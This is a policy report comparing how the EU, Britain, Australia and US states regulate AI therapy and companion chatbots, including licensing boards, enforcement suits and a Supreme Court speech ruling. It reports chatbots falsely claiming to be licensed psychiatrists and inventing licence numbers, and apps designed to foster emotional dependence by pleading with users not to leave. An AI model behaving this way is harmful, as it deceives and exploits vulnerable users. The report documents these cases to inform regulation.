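Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies to any AI system that interacts directly with people, whatever its risk level. Providers must make sure that users know by their first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50 sets no schedule for reminders, whereas Utah requires a new notice after a user has been away for seven days and whenever a user asks whether they are dealing with AI.

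The rule probably does little to reduce dependence, because most people who talk to a companion every night know that it is software. The rule is much more useful against a chatbot that claims to be a human psychologist.

### Could the ban on manipulation reach a chatbot that fosters dependence?

Article 5 prohibits some AI practices altogether, and two of its bans are relevant to mental health support. Point (a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Point (b) covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

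The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act give the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent. They count this as significant harm because it could lead to addiction-like behaviour or suicide. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they make it difficult for a company to argue that Article 5 doesn't cover harm from dependence.

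Article 5's other conditions are harder to apply. If a company finds that its chatbot keeps people longer by pleading with them when they try to leave, and trains it to plead more, that looks like a manipulative technique. But someone may become just as dependent on a chatbot that is simply patient, kind and available at 3 a.m., and it is hard to identify a technique that impaired their judgement. This second case is probably more common, and Article 5 probably doesn't cover it.

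Point (b) has a similar gap. Loneliness isn't on its list, although a lawyer could try to fit it under "social situation". Long-term depression may well count as a disability. But the Act's recitals protect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, so a certified device used as directed would be hard to challenge. A regulator would also have to show that the chatbot's design caused the harm, even though the user may have been withdrawing from other people before she downloaded it. These arguments matter to companies because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

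### The dates now in force

The EU pushed back the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to technical standards that weren't ready.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Article 5, including the bans on manipulation and exploitation |
| August 2, 2026 | Article 50's duty to disclose AI; the Commission's AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
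| December 2, 2026 | New Article 5 bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties, including Article 14, for AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

Article 14 doesn't yet bind any therapy chatbot. A system already on the market by August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties until its maker changes its design significantly. A fixed programme like deprexis would benefit from this exemption if it counted as AI, but a generative chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months would soon lose it.

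The July regulation also requires the Commission to decide by August 2, 2027 which high-risk duties to relax where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission may relax Article 14, on human oversight, but the case for doing so is weak because the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent article.

### The proposed reform of device law

A separate bill poses a larger threat to Article 14. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated December 16, 2025, would simplify the Medical Device Regulation and amend the list of product laws attached to the AI Act. It would move device law from Section A of that list to Section B, as the July 2026 changes did for machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 50 are not among them. Read literally,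 the change would leave a certified AI therapist with fewer duties under the AI Act than an uncertified wellness coach, unless device law added its own requirements.

The reform would also relax the classification rules for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). If a mental health chatbot dropped to class I as a result, its maker would no longer need a notified body.

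The reform isn't law yet, because the European Parliament and the Council of member states must still agree on a final text. In June 2026, member states supported the reform's aims but still had work to do on a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. The Council adopted its position on December 8, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

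TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning is consistent with what a move to Section B would do.

### The United Kingdom's test of purpose and function

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, based on the EU directives that came before the current EU regulation. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules, so the EU's reform matters there as well. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes the reform.

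The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under the guidance, a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its functions are sophisticated enough. An app that claims to treat anxiety but only displays fixed text and videos may fall outside device law because its functions are too simple. An app that gives tailored responses to what a person types is much more likely to be a device. A generative chatbot easily meets the condition on functions, so its status depends on its purpose.

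The UK's 2002 regulations are less strict on therapy software than the EU's Rule 11. Much of it falls in class I, which lets makers certify their own products. Software that makes a diagnosis can reach class IIa, as Limbic's chatbot for NHS referrals did in 2023. The MHRA has planned for some time to move more software into higher classes. Until it does, the same AI therapist could need a notified body's approval in the EU but no such approval in Great Britain. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

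The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which products to use, but doesn't decide what companies may sell. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, including deprexis, while their makers gathered more evidence. NHS talking therapy services were to assess patients before they started, and a practitioner or therapist was to support them throughout. NICE therefore calls for more clinician involvement than British device law does, but only for products that the NHS provides.

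Slingshot AI's complaint that Britain had no clear pathway for Ash is partly fair. Slingshot could have used the pathway for medical devices by claiming a medical purpose and producing the evidence. But Britain has no category for a chatbot whose maker says it does not provide treatment, even though many users seek treatment from it. In January 2026 the MHRA also advised people who use mental health apps on what to check before trusting one, according to the NCPS summary cited earlier.

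In February 2026 the UK government promised to bring all AI chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, such as material encouraging suicide. Those duties do not address the risk that someone comes to talk only to a chatbot, which can happen even if it never produces illegal content.

### Australia's exclusion for guideline-based tools

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a condition. Since February 2021, however, Australia has excluded many digital mental health tools from device law. The exclusion covers tools that follow established clinical practice guidelines, provided that they cite the guidelines and display them for the user to review.

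Australia's approach is nearly the reverse of the EU's. In the EU, an app that openly offers CBT for depression is a medical device because of that claim. In Australia, the same app could escape regulation by showing the guideline its CBT came from. This reasoning is sensible enough for a digital workbook, since a reader can compare the exercises with the source. It works badly for a generative chatbot, because few people in distress would check a reply against a clinical guideline, and nobody can show the basis for a reply before the software writes it. A chatbot maker would therefore struggle to claim the exclusion honestly.

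Australia has an unusually direct rule for classifying software that doesn't qualify for the exclusion, based on the harm that the therapy itself could do to the person receiving it. Software is in class III if its therapy could cause death or severe deterioration, class IIb if it could cause serious harm, class IIa if it could cause lesser harm, and class I if it could cause no harm. Psychological dependence could count as harm under that wording, although the rule doesn't mention it.

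The TGA reviewed its rules on software and AI through a public consultation in 2024 and reported the results in July 2025. It found the framework broadly sound and said the exclusion for digital mental health tools needed further review, but did not remove it. The TGA had good reason to hesitate. Without the exclusion, makers of simple, low-risk CBT programmes, including some universities and charities, would face the same paperwork as companies selling AI therapists. A narrower exclusion covering only tools with fixed content would avoid most of that problem.

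### Where this leaves general-purpose chatbots

As in the United States, ChatGPT and its rivals aren't medical devices under any of these laws as long as their makers don't promote them for a medical purpose. According to the TGA's published advice on AI, a general language model isn't a device, but a company that adapts one for diagnosis or treatment has made a device.

Of the three, only the EU has a general AI law, and it applies to such chatbots even when they aren't medical devices. Their makers must disclose that the chatbots are AI and must not manipulate users in the ways that Article 5 forbids. Since the July 2026 changes, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive power to supervise systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities supervise small wellness apps that use another company's model.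 If a regulator ever brings a case about dependence under Article 5, the first target could well be a product that medical device regulators have no power over.

The United Kingdom will rely mainly on online safety law. In Australia, the online safety regulator, eSafety, has industry codes that since March 2026 have required chatbot services to keep children from sexual content and material on self-harm, but the codes do little for adults.

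### The example app in the three systems

| Version | European Union | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wellness coach | Not a device; Articles 5 and 50 apply | Not a device if it claims no medical purpose | Not a device |
| B, AI therapist | Device, class IIb or III; high-risk AI from August 2028 | Device, perhaps only class I | Device, with a class that depends on possible harm |
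| C, supplied by a clinic | Class IIa if a specialist chooses the therapy; high-risk AI from August 2028 | Device if the maker intends it as treatment | Device, unless it shows the guidelines it follows |

The rules differ most for Version B. If it scores a user's depression each week and adjusts their exercises to match, the EU's guidance puts it in class III, the same class as devices that can kill people when they fail. In Britain, its maker might be able to certify it without outside review. This difference is almost entirely due to the age of the two sets of rules.

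EU law is most lenient toward Version C because a specialist is involved. It is less clear that the nightly comforting belongs in class IIa, since no specialist chooses what the chatbot writes then. A notified body might reasonably ask the company to limit the software to exercises that the therapist has assigned or to accept a higher class.

The EU's rules best protect the woman who no longer calls her sister if she uses version B or C. The maker must keep monitoring for side effects, and from 2028 a person must be able to intervene. In Germany, if version C were a listed digital health application (DiGA), she would also need a new prescription or approval after about three months. With version A, she gets one notice, on the first night, that she is talking to a machine.

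## What do licensing boards and professional associations ask for?

Licensing boards are state bodies that license clinicians, investigate complaints and can suspend or revoke licences. Professional associations are private organisations that publish advice and lobby legislators. They can expel members but can't stop them from practising. Boards and associations largely agree that clinicians must take responsibility for any AI they use with clients. They agree less on whether AI should talk to clients at all. The most detailed proposals on dependence on AI come from an association.

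### The California board and SB 903

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses the state's marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counsellors and educational psychologists. On May 8, 2026, it took a "support if amended" position on SB 903, the AI therapy bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The board's *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the changes it wanted and what the bill's author had done about each by July.

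The bill's author accepted several of the board's suggestions. He added educational psychologists and social work interns to the list of licensed professionals, and he required a professional to review any AI analysis of a client's progress. He didn't extend that requirement to therapy notes prepared by AI, although the board had suggested he consider it.

The board also wanted clients to consent in writing before AI recorded or transcribed a session. The July text still accepted spoken consent if it was noted in the record. In the board's view, a written form proves that the client knew about the AI, helps to prevent disputes and gives investigators something to check. These reasons make sense for a body that has to prove violations, but a signed form doesn't make the AI any better for the client.

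The board was more permissive than Illinois on apps. It thought that skill-building apps based on CBT could help clients who were also seeing a licensed professional, and it recommended that the bill's author consider explicitly allowing them, with guardrails. It described these apps as offering guided exercises, coping strategies and educational content, which would fit version C's exercises but probably not the comfort it offers at night. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had asked for much the same thing.

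### The complaints it received and the ones it expected

The board reported receiving "a few" complaints about AI in therapy in the previous year and described three. One therapist used AI to write notes although the client had refused consent. Another accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool. A third used AI to guide interactions with a client during a session. None of these complaints involved a client talking to a chatbot or coming to rely on one. This probably reflects who complains to licensing boards more than what happens to users, since someone harmed by an app may have no therapist to report.

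The board thought SB 903 could raise complaints about licensees by 5%, or 150 a year, and asked for a half-time analyst to handle them. These figures imply that the board already receives about 3,000 complaints a year and that the analyst would spend roughly seven hours on each new one. The board doesn't explain how it arrived at 5%, and a handful of known cases is weak evidence for predicting 150.

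The estimate also leaves out the cases that would have been hardest to handle. SB 903 made employers responsible for AI they required or authorised their staff to use, but the board didn't know who would have jurisdiction over employers. It was also unsure who would have jurisdiction over chatbots. The bill sent violations to the "appropriate" licensing board, which is easy to identify if a chatbot claims to be a psychologist. If a chatbot treats depression without claiming any profession, the case could belong to the Medical Board, the Board of Psychology, the Board of Behavioral Sciences or the Board of Registered Nursing. The board's staff had raised this problem in an earlier *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the April text, and the July amendments didn't address it.

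The problem remained after the veto, because AB 489, the California law against AI that poses as a licensed professional, also assigns violations to the "applicable" board. A chatbot can break that law by implying that a licensed person is giving advice, without specifying which licence. Version B raises this problem because "therapist" could suggest several Californian licences. The vaguer a chatbot is about its profession, the less clear it may be which board regulates the company.

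### What other boards expect of clinicians

The California Board of Psychology interprets AB 489 as also imposing duties on its own licensees. Its *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* tells them to label AI-generated content, including chat replies, and never to pass it off as their own judgement. A psychologist who fails to check AI output may face allegations of negligence or of aiding unlicensed practice. A psychologist who gave clients version C and never read their conversations would risk such allegations, even though AB 489 doesn't require her to approve each reply.

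The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) brings together psychology regulators in the United States and Canada. ASPPB's *AI in Psychological Practice* tells them that "regulatory bodies govern people, not AI". It says that if AI contributes to harm, a board should examine how the psychologist used the AI, whether she evaluated its output critically, and whether her records show independent judgement.

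ASPPB's *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards* presents the views of regulators in Arizona, New Mexico, Minnesota, Missouri, Ontario and Quebec. All six agree that psychologists remain accountable when they use AI. "We cannot defer responsibility to the technology," says Tony DeBono, the Ontario registrar. They agree less on what psychologists may do with AI. Quebec's regulator doesn't prohibit it as a support and relies on clinical judgement, whereas Arizona's board has not endorsed it for diagnosis, risk assessment or psychological testing. Minnesota's board discusses AI at every meeting but has not proposed legislation on generative AI. The regulators write about the psychologist's conduct, and none discusses clients who become dependent on a tool, though Quebec's list of factors for judging responsibility includes potential harm to the client.

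The American Association of State Counseling Boards issued guidance for counselling boards, *Supporting the Safe and Ethical Use of AI in Mental Health Counseling*, in November 2024, and staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached it to their April analysis. Under the guidance, counsellors remain responsible for their care whatever tools they use, and clients may opt out of AI, even if that means finding another counsellor. When in doubt, a counsellor should handle a crisis with a human response. The guidance also states that tools should not interfere with human relationships, and it includes family, friends and co-workers among the relationships that make improvement last.

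That last principle fits the case of the woman who no longer calls her sister better than anything the psychology regulators propose. If her counsellor had given her version C, someone could complain to the board that the tool had taken her sister's place. But the guidance is advice to boards, so the complaint would still have to be based on a breach of state rules or a professional code.

Outside the United States and Canada, Colombia's college of psychologists has posted *Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026), whose principles include human oversight and professional competence. Britain has less scope for this kind of regulation because its law doesn't reserve the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist", so no board could accuse a chatbot of misusing them. Associations such as the National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society can set standards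 only for their own members.

### What the associations want

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, but it accepts them as a possible supplement to an ongoing relationship with a therapist and doesn't ask for a ban on AI that talks to clients. The association therefore objects more to version A used alone than to version C, which is nearly the reverse of the result in Illinois.

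One of the advisory's eight recommendations is about dependence. The association wants developers to add prompts to take breaks, make chatbots less human-like and limit their memory, so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. It also wants legislators to limit features that foster high emotional dependence, such as displays of empathy meant to keep people talking. But a chatbot that forgets every conversation can't detect that a user has been raising the same worry for a month, although the company could still count that user's visits.

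The advice to users is to watch for warning signs, such as preferring the chatbot to people or hiding their use. This is reasonable for someone who has just started using a chatbot, but it does little to protect someone who has tried to stop and can't. The advice to clinicians is more promising. They should raise the subject of chatbots with patients and agree with them on when and how to use one. A therapist who did this might find out about version A, which no law requires anyone to tell her about.

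The association recommends independent audits before release, then continuing human audits of a representative sample of conversations, which is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. Its separate guidance for practitioners, summarised in Ethical Psychology's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025), emphasises patient safety, privacy, equity and competence.

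The American Psychiatric Association focuses more on requiring human involvement. Its slides for the FDA's advisory committee, *Patient-Provider Considerations in the Use of Gen AI* (Trainum, 2025), recommend mandatory clinical involvement in high-risk contexts and suggest that regulators consider human-in-the-loop requirements, but don't specify what the human would have to do. They also list parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments) among the considerations for patients.

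Groups use "human in the loop" to mean different things. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026), AMIA, an association for medical informatics, uses it to mean ways to escalate a case to a person, ongoing monitoring, and openness about the roles of the AI and the human. A chatbot could meet all of these conditions without a person approving any of its messages.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, listed emotional dependency first among the risks it raised with Congress in April 2026, according to its *Top stories of Advocacy Update* (2026). The AMA also wants chatbots to have to disclose whether any human oversees them, as its *AI chatbots and mental health* explains. None of the other bodies asks for this. In version A, the notice would tell the user that no human oversees the chatbot.

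The AMA also wants the FDA to review chatbots whenever their output works as clinical care rather than general information (*AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots*, Medical Economics, 2026). The psychologists' association made a similar request to the FDA's committee, asking policymakers to address the gap between what companies say their products are for and how people use them (Wright, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025). Either change would weaken the intended-use test on which device law now rests, and could bring version A and perhaps ChatGPT under device regulation. Neither association explains how the FDA would review a general-purpose chatbot that both treats depression and plans holidays.

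| Body | AI talking to clients | Checks by a clinician | Dependence | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Board of Behavioral Sciences | Open to CBT skill apps alongside treatment | Review of AI analysis of client progress | No request in its SB 903 comments | Unclear if a chatbot claims no profession |
| California Board of Psychology | Label it; it can't replace a psychologist's judgement | Review all AI material used | Not covered in its advisory | The licensee, and anyone who misuses a title |
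| American Association of State Counseling Boards | Allowed within scope of practice, with consent | Assess tools before use; humans handle doubtful crises | Tools must not interfere with relationships | The counsellor |
| American Psychological Association | As a supplement to a therapist | Human audits of sampled conversations | Breaks, less memory, fewer human-like features | Developers and clinicians, each for their part |
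| American Psychiatric Association | Clinical involvement where risk is high | Consider human-in-the-loop rules | Lists one-sided attachments | Raises physician responsibility and liability |
| American Medical Association | To complement care, not replace it | Disclose whether a human oversees the chatbot | Names it as a serious risk | Companies, through federal safeguards |

Social workers are not in the table, but they have influenced the law. Bob Morgan, the Illinois legislator who drafted the state's act, began work on it after a group of social workers asked him to look into therapy bots, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*. The California chapter of the National Association of Social Workers also joined the Board of Behavioral Sciences' listening session on AI in November 2025.

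### Where members disagree

In a January survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists, 77% favoured requiring FDA clearance for AI therapy apps, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). They were almost evenly divided on AI-assisted therapy itself. 40% considered it riskier than traditional approaches, 38% thought it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were unsure. Most thought AI would be useful for anxiety (59%) and depression (54%), but 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders.

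Psychologists' views seem to depend on the patient. In an April 2026 survey, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% were concerned about certain patients doing so, so many held both views. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* also reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills and 36% had patients who were developing some dependency.

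Those percentages count psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with just one worrying patient is included in the 36%. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with strong feelings about chatbots may have been more likely to answer. Even so, similar shares saw benefit and dependency.

A profession's licensing board and its association can also take opposite sides. The Osteopathic Medical Board of California, which licenses some of the state's doctors, supported SB 903, while the California Medical Association opposed the bill unless it was amended.

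### Protecting clients or protecting jobs?

Professions that ask legislators to reserve work for licence holders stand to gain if the legislators agree. Illinois's licensing department, IDFPR, said in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the act would protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. When the psychologists' association listed AI's threats for the FDA committee, it included the replacement of human labour alongside bias and weak testing. A health workers' union co-sponsored SB 903, and the state's labour federation supported it.

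People who want to enter the professions have made related criticisms of licensing bodies. ASPPB paused its plan to make state boards require a second licensing exam after strong resistance, including a Federal Trade Commission complaint, Psychotherapy Notes reported. That dispute was about human applicants, but in both cases the question is whether a requirement protects the public or merely limits who can compete.

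The design of the Illinois act gives some support to the charge that it protects therapists from competition, because the products it bans are the ones that compete with them most directly. Its ban on clinic chatbots, even supervised ones, also protects psychologists whom clinics might otherwise not hire.

But therapists have little reason to fear for their jobs at the moment. Vaile Wright, who leads the American Psychological Association's work on health care innovation, cites federal projections in her slides that the supply of behavioural health providers will fall short of demand through 2037. Only 24% of psychologists in the association's survey thought that patients would one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals. Wright has also acknowledged the limits of bans, telling Marketplace that laws like the one in Illinois miss people who turn to ChatGPT and Character.AI for support.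 She foresees mental health chatbots that companies have tested rigorously and that humans monitor.

The professions reply mainly by pointing to therapists' training, duty of care and accountability. According to the American Psychological Association, licensed providers have specialised clinical training, follow a code of ethics, must report potential harm and answer to a state board. SB 903's author added that a therapist brings a duty of care that AI can't replicate. In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), a representative of the association said that some chatbots had encouraged users' dangerous beliefs, and that a human therapist who gave the same answers could have lost their licence or faced a lawsuit or prosecution.

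The argument based on training is the most likely to weaken with time, because it depends on what AI can't yet do, and the FDA is already considering competence tests modelled on those for clinicians. The arguments based on duty of care and accountability are likely to last longer. A therapist must attend to a particular client over months, and can lose her livelihood if she neglects him. However, these arguments support making somebody answerable, which could be a company or a licensed person. They also give therapists more reason to check an AI's replies for errors than to ask how often a client uses it, since the boards' published questions about AI complaints concern the therapist's review, records and judgement.

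## Are the rules enforced, and can they survive legal challenge?

State authorities have sued chatbot companies repeatedly since the start of 2026, but mostly under older licensing or consumer-protection laws. The new laws on AI therapy have produced less visible enforcement. They also face legal threats from constitutional protections for speech, which the US Supreme Court strengthened for talk therapy in March 2026, and from a federal effort to override state AI laws.

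### Penalties in Illinois and Nevada

By early December 2026, no penalties had been reported under the Illinois or Nevada act, 16 months after the Illinois act took effect and 17 months after Nevada's. There may be investigations that have not been made public.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected problems with the Illinois act. He asked in the Daily Herald whether companies could comply by putting a disclaimer on their websites, or whether any chatbot that describes itself as a therapist could be penalized. The act bans advertising therapy as well as providing it, so a disclaimer shouldn't protect version B, the example app sold as an AI therapist. How the act applies to version A, the wellness coach, remains uncertain.

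The department is likely to receive few reports. A user who likes an app has no reason to report it, and a clinic that quietly gives clients a chatbot won't report itself. The act has had some effect even without penalties, since Slingshot AI blocked Illinois users from Ash before receiving one.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's Department of State and its Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, on May 1, 2026. They sued under the Medical Practice Act, which was written to regulate people. It forbids anyone to practise medicine, or attempt to offer to practise it, without a licence, and it lets the board ask a court to stop the conduct. The board doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, which is the hardest part of a private lawsuit.

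The facts come from one investigator's test, described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). He opened a free account in Harrisburg, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April the character had about 45,500 user interactions.

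The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and seven years in practice. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number.

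The state argues that the company itself practises medicine by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor in conversations with the public. It has asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop, but hasn't asked for a doctor to supervise the conversations. In effect, the state is applying a responsibility rule, under which the company answers for what its software tells people.

In a statement quoted by News From The States, Character.AI defended itself by saying it adds "robust disclaimers" telling users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert describes Emilie as a user-created character.

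This argument has some merit. "You are her patient" reads like an invitation to role-play, and novelists aren't sued for writing fictional doctors who have no licence. But when the investigator asked directly about a licence, the chatbot gave a false answer and a licence number, which weakens any disclaimer on the same screen. A user wrote Emilie's description, but the company's model generated the licence number. That should make it harder for the company to use the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

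No ruling had been reported by early December, and the suit did not quickly stop chatbots from posing as licensed doctors. A month after the filing, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) described a reporter's test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter typed in a description to generate a doctor, so some of these bots were doing roughly what he had set them up to do. Even so, none of the five services reliably blocked its bots from inventing a medical licence.

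The Medical Practice Act works well against an AI character that claims to be a psychiatrist. It would be much weaker against one that calls itself a good listener, and it doesn't regulate how often people use the app.

### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

In June 2025, well before Pennsylvania sued, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) complained about therapy bots to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. The complaint accused Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of enabling therapist characters to practise without a licence. Since then, most of the action has come from attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, and very little from licensing boards.

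| Authority | Date | Target | Basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas attorney general | August 2025 | Character.AI, Meta | Bots presented as mental health professionals | Investigation |
| FTC | September 2025 | Seven companies | Power to conduct studies | Inquiry |
| Kentucky attorney general | January 2026 | Character.AI and its founders | Consumer law, harm to minors | Suit filed; company now bankrupt |
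| Pennsylvania Board of Medicine | May 2026 | Character.AI | Medical licensing law | No reported ruling; company now bankrupt |
| Florida attorney general | June 2026 | OpenAI | Consumer law | No ruling by late October |
| At least six more states | October 2026 | OpenAI | Consumer law | No ruling by late October |

The Texas investigation is the closest of these to AI therapy. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* contrasts it with Pennsylvania's narrower focus on chatbots that claim to hold a licence.

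The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone, so the orders are not findings of wrongdoing. The question about engagement is more relevant to users becoming dependent on chatbots than anything in the Pennsylvania case.

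The suits against OpenAI matter because they involve a general-purpose chatbot, which therapy statutes and device law mostly don't cover. Moen (2026) compiled court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that no court had yet held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Private plaintiffs are also making licensing arguments. One suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment.

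### Enforcement against a bankrupt company

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days later, dozens of attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They had been negotiating safety and privacy terms with the company but hadn't reached an agreement before the bankruptcy.

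In their notice, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they wanted any buyer to remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, check ages by something better than a declared birthdate, restrict open-ended chats for minors and provide crisis safeguards. They also wanted users to be able to delete their data before any sale. None of these conditions would limit how heavily an adult uses the service or require the company to notice heavy use.

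The states were particularly worried about the chats, which include users' disclosures about their mental health. They argued that removing names wouldn't make some conversations anonymous, because people mention their jobs, homes and locations. The main privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law applies only if a company promised not to transfer users' data, and according to Bot Mutiny, Character.AI's policy made no such promise.

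A draft contract for the sale of Character.ai then left out all nine of the states' conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The coalition opposing the sale of user data included 41 states and the District of Columbia at the time of Giella's count (*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

On December 2 the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million to keep the platform running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and promises that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. To keep the second promise, the company must know its users' ages, and the states believe it misclassified many minors as adults. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7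 and 8, and the company expects to close the deal around the end of the month.

Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but governments can generally continue cases that enforce regulatory law, so Pennsylvania can probably still pursue its order. By January, though, the defendant may no longer run the website. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of most claims against the seller. Unless the sale order provides otherwise, Pennsylvania may have to start again with the new owner.

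### How companies have responded

Companies have mostly reacted before anyone penalised them. Some have withdrawn, as Slingshot did in Illinois and later in Britain. Others have dropped the word "therapy", as Earkick did, and Slingshot too when it relabelled Ash a "wellbeing app". Renaming is the easiest response, and it is enough to comply with a law that regulates only claims.

Adding clinicians costs more and changes the service, and there is little sign so far that state bans push wellness apps to hire therapists. Limbic's voice agent, one of the FDA's pilot products, has a clinician overseeing it, but the supervised programme it is entering requires this, so it isn't evidence that the bans have that effect.

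Character.AI took a fourth approach and removed open-ended chat for people under 18 in late 2025. The states replied that the change covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, and that a buyer of the company could reverse it. The last objection applies to every voluntary measure described here.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Chiles v. Salazar

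Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. A 2019 state law prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them offer acceptance and support for identity exploration. Counsellors who broke the law could be fined, put on probation or lose their licence. Chiles argued that the law, as applied to her conversations, violated her First Amendment right to free speech.

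The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, which meant the state needed little more than a rational reason for it. On March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that talk therapy is speech, that calling it "treatment" doesn't turn it into conduct, and that licensed professionals have much the same free speech protection as everyone else. Colorado's law also allowed one view and forbade its opposite, and courts almost never uphold that kind of discrimination. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review.

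Colorado had pointed to the long history of licensing. Gorsuch answered that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, and that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications and don't dictate opinions.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed but wrote that a law restricting what counsellors talk about without favouring one side would raise "a different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Chiles was providing health care to minors and that states have always regulated health care.

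### Does Chiles weaken bans on AI therapy?

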